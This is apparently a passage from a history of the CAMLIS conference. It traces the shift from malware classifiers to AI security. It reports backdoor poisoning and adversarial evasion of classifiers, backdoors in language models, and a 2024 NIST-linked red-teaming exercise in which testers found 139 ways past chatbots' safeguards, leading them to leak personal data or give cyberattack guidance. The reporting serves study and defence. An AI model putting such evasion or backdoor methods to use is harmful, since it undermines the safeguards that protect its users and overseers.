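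Interest in malware seems to have peaked in 2019. The word appears in 4 of the 21 titles from 2018, 8 of the 19 from 2019 and 1 of the 14 from 2025. Judging by the abstracts, 15 of the 19 talks in 2019 concerned malware in some way. Four titles from 2025 mention language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but none from 2018 or 2019 do.

### From unusual programs to machine-written rules

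Bobby Filar's work shows how the subject changed. Filar spoke in 2018 and 2019 and co-wrote one of the 2025 papers.

In the 2019 talk, Filar and David French, a colleague at Endgame, presented a system called ProblemChild. Most malware classifiers examined one file at a time. Skilled intruders can avoid them by using legitimate programs already on the computer, so that no single file looks malicious. However, it may be unusual for one of those programs to have started another. ProblemChild estimated the probability of each "child" program given the "parent" that launched it. Suppose a word processor has started other programs 10,000 times and only two of them were command shells, which let a user control the computer by typing instructions. The probability of a command shell given that parent is 2 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0002, which is low enough that an analyst would want to know about it.

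Rare events are often harmless, though, so ProblemChild also linked related events into a graph and looked for clusters that might form one longer attack. Rare pairings raised a cluster's priority and common ones lowered it. Filar and French tested the system on a replay of a 2018 MITRE evaluation based on a known hacking group, to compare it with other security companies' products.

Filar and French noted that vendors usually wrote rules by hand to catch such events. A detection rule specifies which pattern of events should make security software raise an alert. In 2025 Anna Bertiger, Filar and five co-authors published *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, on rules written by language models. An analyst can read a rule and correct it, which is harder with a classifier's score. But a rule can look sensible and still miss the attack or set off thousands of false alarms,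 so a company needs to test rules before relying on them. With language models, the field returned to rules, which the early malware classifiers were meant to improve on.

In another defensive talk in 2019, Apoorva Joshi of FireEye presented a model that judged web addresses in emails by their text alone. In tests on five sets of 200,000 addresses, it missed 0.1% of the malicious ones, and its overall accuracy was 92%. If both figures come from the same setting of the model, nearly all its errors were false alarms, and it must have flagged at least 8% of harmless addresses. FireEye used the model as part of a larger detection engine, and Joshi reported that the engine's detections of malicious addresses rose by 22%.

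### Attacks on models before chatbots

Attacks on models were already a distinct subject at CAMLIS by 2019. All four talks in the last listed session of the first day dealt with how malware classifiers fail against an adversary or how to prevent those failures.

Giorgio Severi, Jim Meyer and Scott Coull of FireEye studied backdoors in malware classifiers. Antivirus companies often train these classifiers on files that the public submits, so an attacker can submit altered files that teach the classifier to treat a hidden mark as a sign that a file is harmless. The attacker can later put the mark on real malware. In the experiments, a small share of altered files was enough. The classifier still did well on ordinary files, so a routine accuracy test would probably not have revealed the backdoor. The researchers designed the attack for someone who knows the model in detail, which many real attackers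 would not, but they also tested how well it worked for attackers who know less.

Evan Yang of Intel described a ransomware detector that was over 98% accurate in testing, with a false alarm rate below 1.4%, but did poorly in real use. Yang's team wrote a harmless imitation of ransomware to probe the detector and found that a minor change in the imitation's behaviour let it evade detection. Andy Applebaum of MITRE trained a program to disguise a well-known piece of malware from a classifier, but the program did about as well as one that made changes at random. Some versions of the malware escaped detection without any disguise.

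As a defence, David Elkind of CrowdStrike proposed training the network on pairs of files that did the same thing, one with meaningless data added, and penalising it whenever it represented the two differently. This made the network much harder to fool by adding such data. Elkind also examined how much detection a company gives up in return.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, gave a talk that year on how to evaluate such defences. He later described it as an introduction to adversarial examples for people not deeply familiar with the field, including how to generate them and how to try to defend against them. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. In 2018 Carlini, Anish Athalye and David Wagner had shown that most of the defences against adversarial examples at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, did not work against stronger attacks.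 Their finding is a reason for caution about Elkind's result too, since an attacker who knows about the defence can alter files in some other way.

The online programme omits Carlini's talk, which may have taken place on the second day between 10:30 and 13:00, where the programme has a gap. Counting it and Parker-Wood's keynote on the privacy of training data, as many as 6 of at least 21 talks in 2019 concerned the security of models. On that count, the increase by 2025 is smaller than the table shows.

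The kind of model under attack had changed more by 2025. In 2019 the targets were malware classifiers, so protecting the model was part of detecting malware. The 2025 papers include one by Kasimir Schulz, Amelia Kawasaki and Leo Ring on backdoors in language models, and one by Edward Raff and colleagues on attacks involving financial reporting. Konstantin Berlin, who in 2019 had explained how Sophos labelled malware on a large scale, co-wrote a paper on protecting language models from attack. Coull, by contrast, co-wrote the only paper with "malware" in its title.

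### The red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS 2024

The most public sign of the programme's move to AI security was an exercise held alongside the 2024 conference, in which volunteers tried to make commercial AI products misbehave. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, ran it in two rounds. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (August 2024) reported that Humane Intelligence was working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and that the second round would take place at CAMLIS.

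The first round took place online as part of a NIST pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The organisers' account, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), put enrolment at 457. Any adult living in the United States could join. Participants tried to break the guardrails, or built-in limits, of three language models. They had to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to invent facts, and a television guide to reveal spoilers. NIST (2025) explained that these tasks stood in for more serious risks. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

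The organisers drew the testers for the second round from the 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams. Four owners had submitted products, which had to be tools for office work. The testers tried to produce failures in six categories of risk. They also had to judge how useful those categories were, because the exercise was partly a trial of NIST AI 600-1 as a guide for testers. That document describes the risks of generative AI and suggests ways to reduce them.

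Kennedy and colleagues called the results "scientifically significant" but published no figures. According to *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, The Decoder's summary of an August 2025 WIRED story, the testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Some systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The systems tested were Meta's Llama model, a platform from Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Some of the risk categories in NIST's AI 600-1 were reportedly too vague to be useful.

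It is hard to say how bad 139 is, because the number of attempts, the number of failures per product and the severity of those failures are not public. Thirty people who had already shown a talent for the task would be expected to find many weaknesses.

One participant also wrote about the event in a series of blog posts. The accounts differ in several details.

| | Kennedy and colleagues | The participant | The Decoder, on WIRED's story |
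|---|---|---|---|
| Government partner | "Undisclosed" | Met staff from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House | NIST |
| People in the online round | 457 | Over 500 | Not given |
| People in Arlington | Drawn from the top 30 | Top 30 invited | About 40 |
| Length | 24–26 October | 24–26 October | Two days |

The participant gave the numbers in *Red Teaming 2* and the dates in *Red Teaming*, a post written before the event. 457 is probably the most reliable figure for the online round, since the organisers had the enrolment records. The 40 people in Arlington may include staff or company representatives, who also attended. The CAMLIS proceedings date the conference to 24–25 October, so either the exercise ran a day longer or the organisers' dates are slightly wrong.

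The undisclosed partner was very likely NIST. Axios had named the agency before the event, and Kennedy and colleagues thank "our colleagues at NIST" in the same paper. They do not explain why their description of the second round omits the partner's name.

### The report that never appeared

The testers' findings went into a report. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the participant wrote that "the report we wrote" was never published, and hinted at a political reason by noting that it was January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office. The Decoder's summary also describes the report as complete but unpublished, and nothing on the public record contradicts this.

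The reason is less certain. Several people told WIRED that the aim was to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. If so, officials probably decided before Trump took office, or at least without waiting for an order. A former NIST employee said that such work had been very hard to publish even under President Biden, which suggests that the change of government was not the only obstacle. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment. The administration's AI plan, published in July 2025, called for this kind of red teaming, so opposition to testing itself is unlikely to be the reason.

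NIST's November 2025 report on the ARIA pilot is a different document. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) covers seven applications from five organisations, tested on the meal, travel and television tasks rather than on office work.

The pilot report shows what the unpublished one might have offered. NIST had annotators read 508 conversations and decide whether the system had broken its guardrails. They found a violation in 49 of the 267 judgements marked as calibrated, or 18%, and could not decide in 111 of the 741 uncalibrated ones. The conversations include ordinary use as well as attacks, so 18% is not a success rate for red teamers. Still, these figures show how often the systems failed and how often it was unclear whether they had, which the total of 139 does not.

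NIST has continued to develop the method, and in September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which explains how to plan such an evaluation. The manual's summary does not mention the exercise in Arlington.

### Is testing the model enough?

At the next CAMLIS, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argued in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming, which began in the military as an exercise in critical thinking, had shrunk for generative AI to a search for flaws in individual models. Many failures arise only when a model interacts with its users and surroundings. For example, an office assistant might correctly summarise a confidential file for an employee who should never have had access to it. Testing the model would not reveal the fault, which lies in the permissions.

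The paper proposes red teaming at two levels, the model and the whole system from its first design to its use. It also makes six recommendations, with an emphasis on teams that combine different kinds of expertise.

The criticism applies only partly to the 2024 exercise. The testers spent a few days using a special interface to look for bad outputs in products that the owners had chosen to submit. They could not see how a company's employees used a product over several months, or which decisions during its development had caused a weakness. But most of the targets were products built around models, including one that answered questions from documents, and the organisers also wanted to assess each provider's approach to security. They had recruited ethicists, lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers, much as Majumdar and colleagues recommend. They also asked the testers to criticise AI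 600-1 itself, which invited some of the critical thinking that the paper describes as missing.

A two-day event cannot examine a product's whole development, and model-level tests are useful because others can repeat them on several products. NIST's ARIA pilot suggests a partial remedy. It combined red teaming with field tests in which people used the applications for everyday tasks. Field tests can reveal problems in how people interact with a system, but not problems in how a company built it.

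### CAMLIS Red

In 2025 the organisers gave practical work of this kind its own day, CAMLIS Red. According to the conference's *Registration FAQ*, it was on 24 October and had separate tickets. The 2024 conference had sold out, so the organisers had some reason to expect an audience for a third day.

The workshop was open to defenders too, although its name suggests attacks. CAMLIS invited talks on threat detection with AI, defences for AI, and AI tools for red teams and the "blue teams" that defend against them. Speakers could propose a 15-minute lightning talk or a 20-minute full talk. They had to describe something concrete that they had already tried in the field and that had affected day-to-day operations. The organisers favoured "operational field notes" over research experiments, a policy closer to the founders' original idea than the main conference's rules are.

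Kennedy and colleagues presented their account of the 2024 exercise at CAMLIS Red. The account met the requirement for field-tested work, but the workshop had no proceedings, so the organisers' own record of the exercise is not in any CAMLIS volume.
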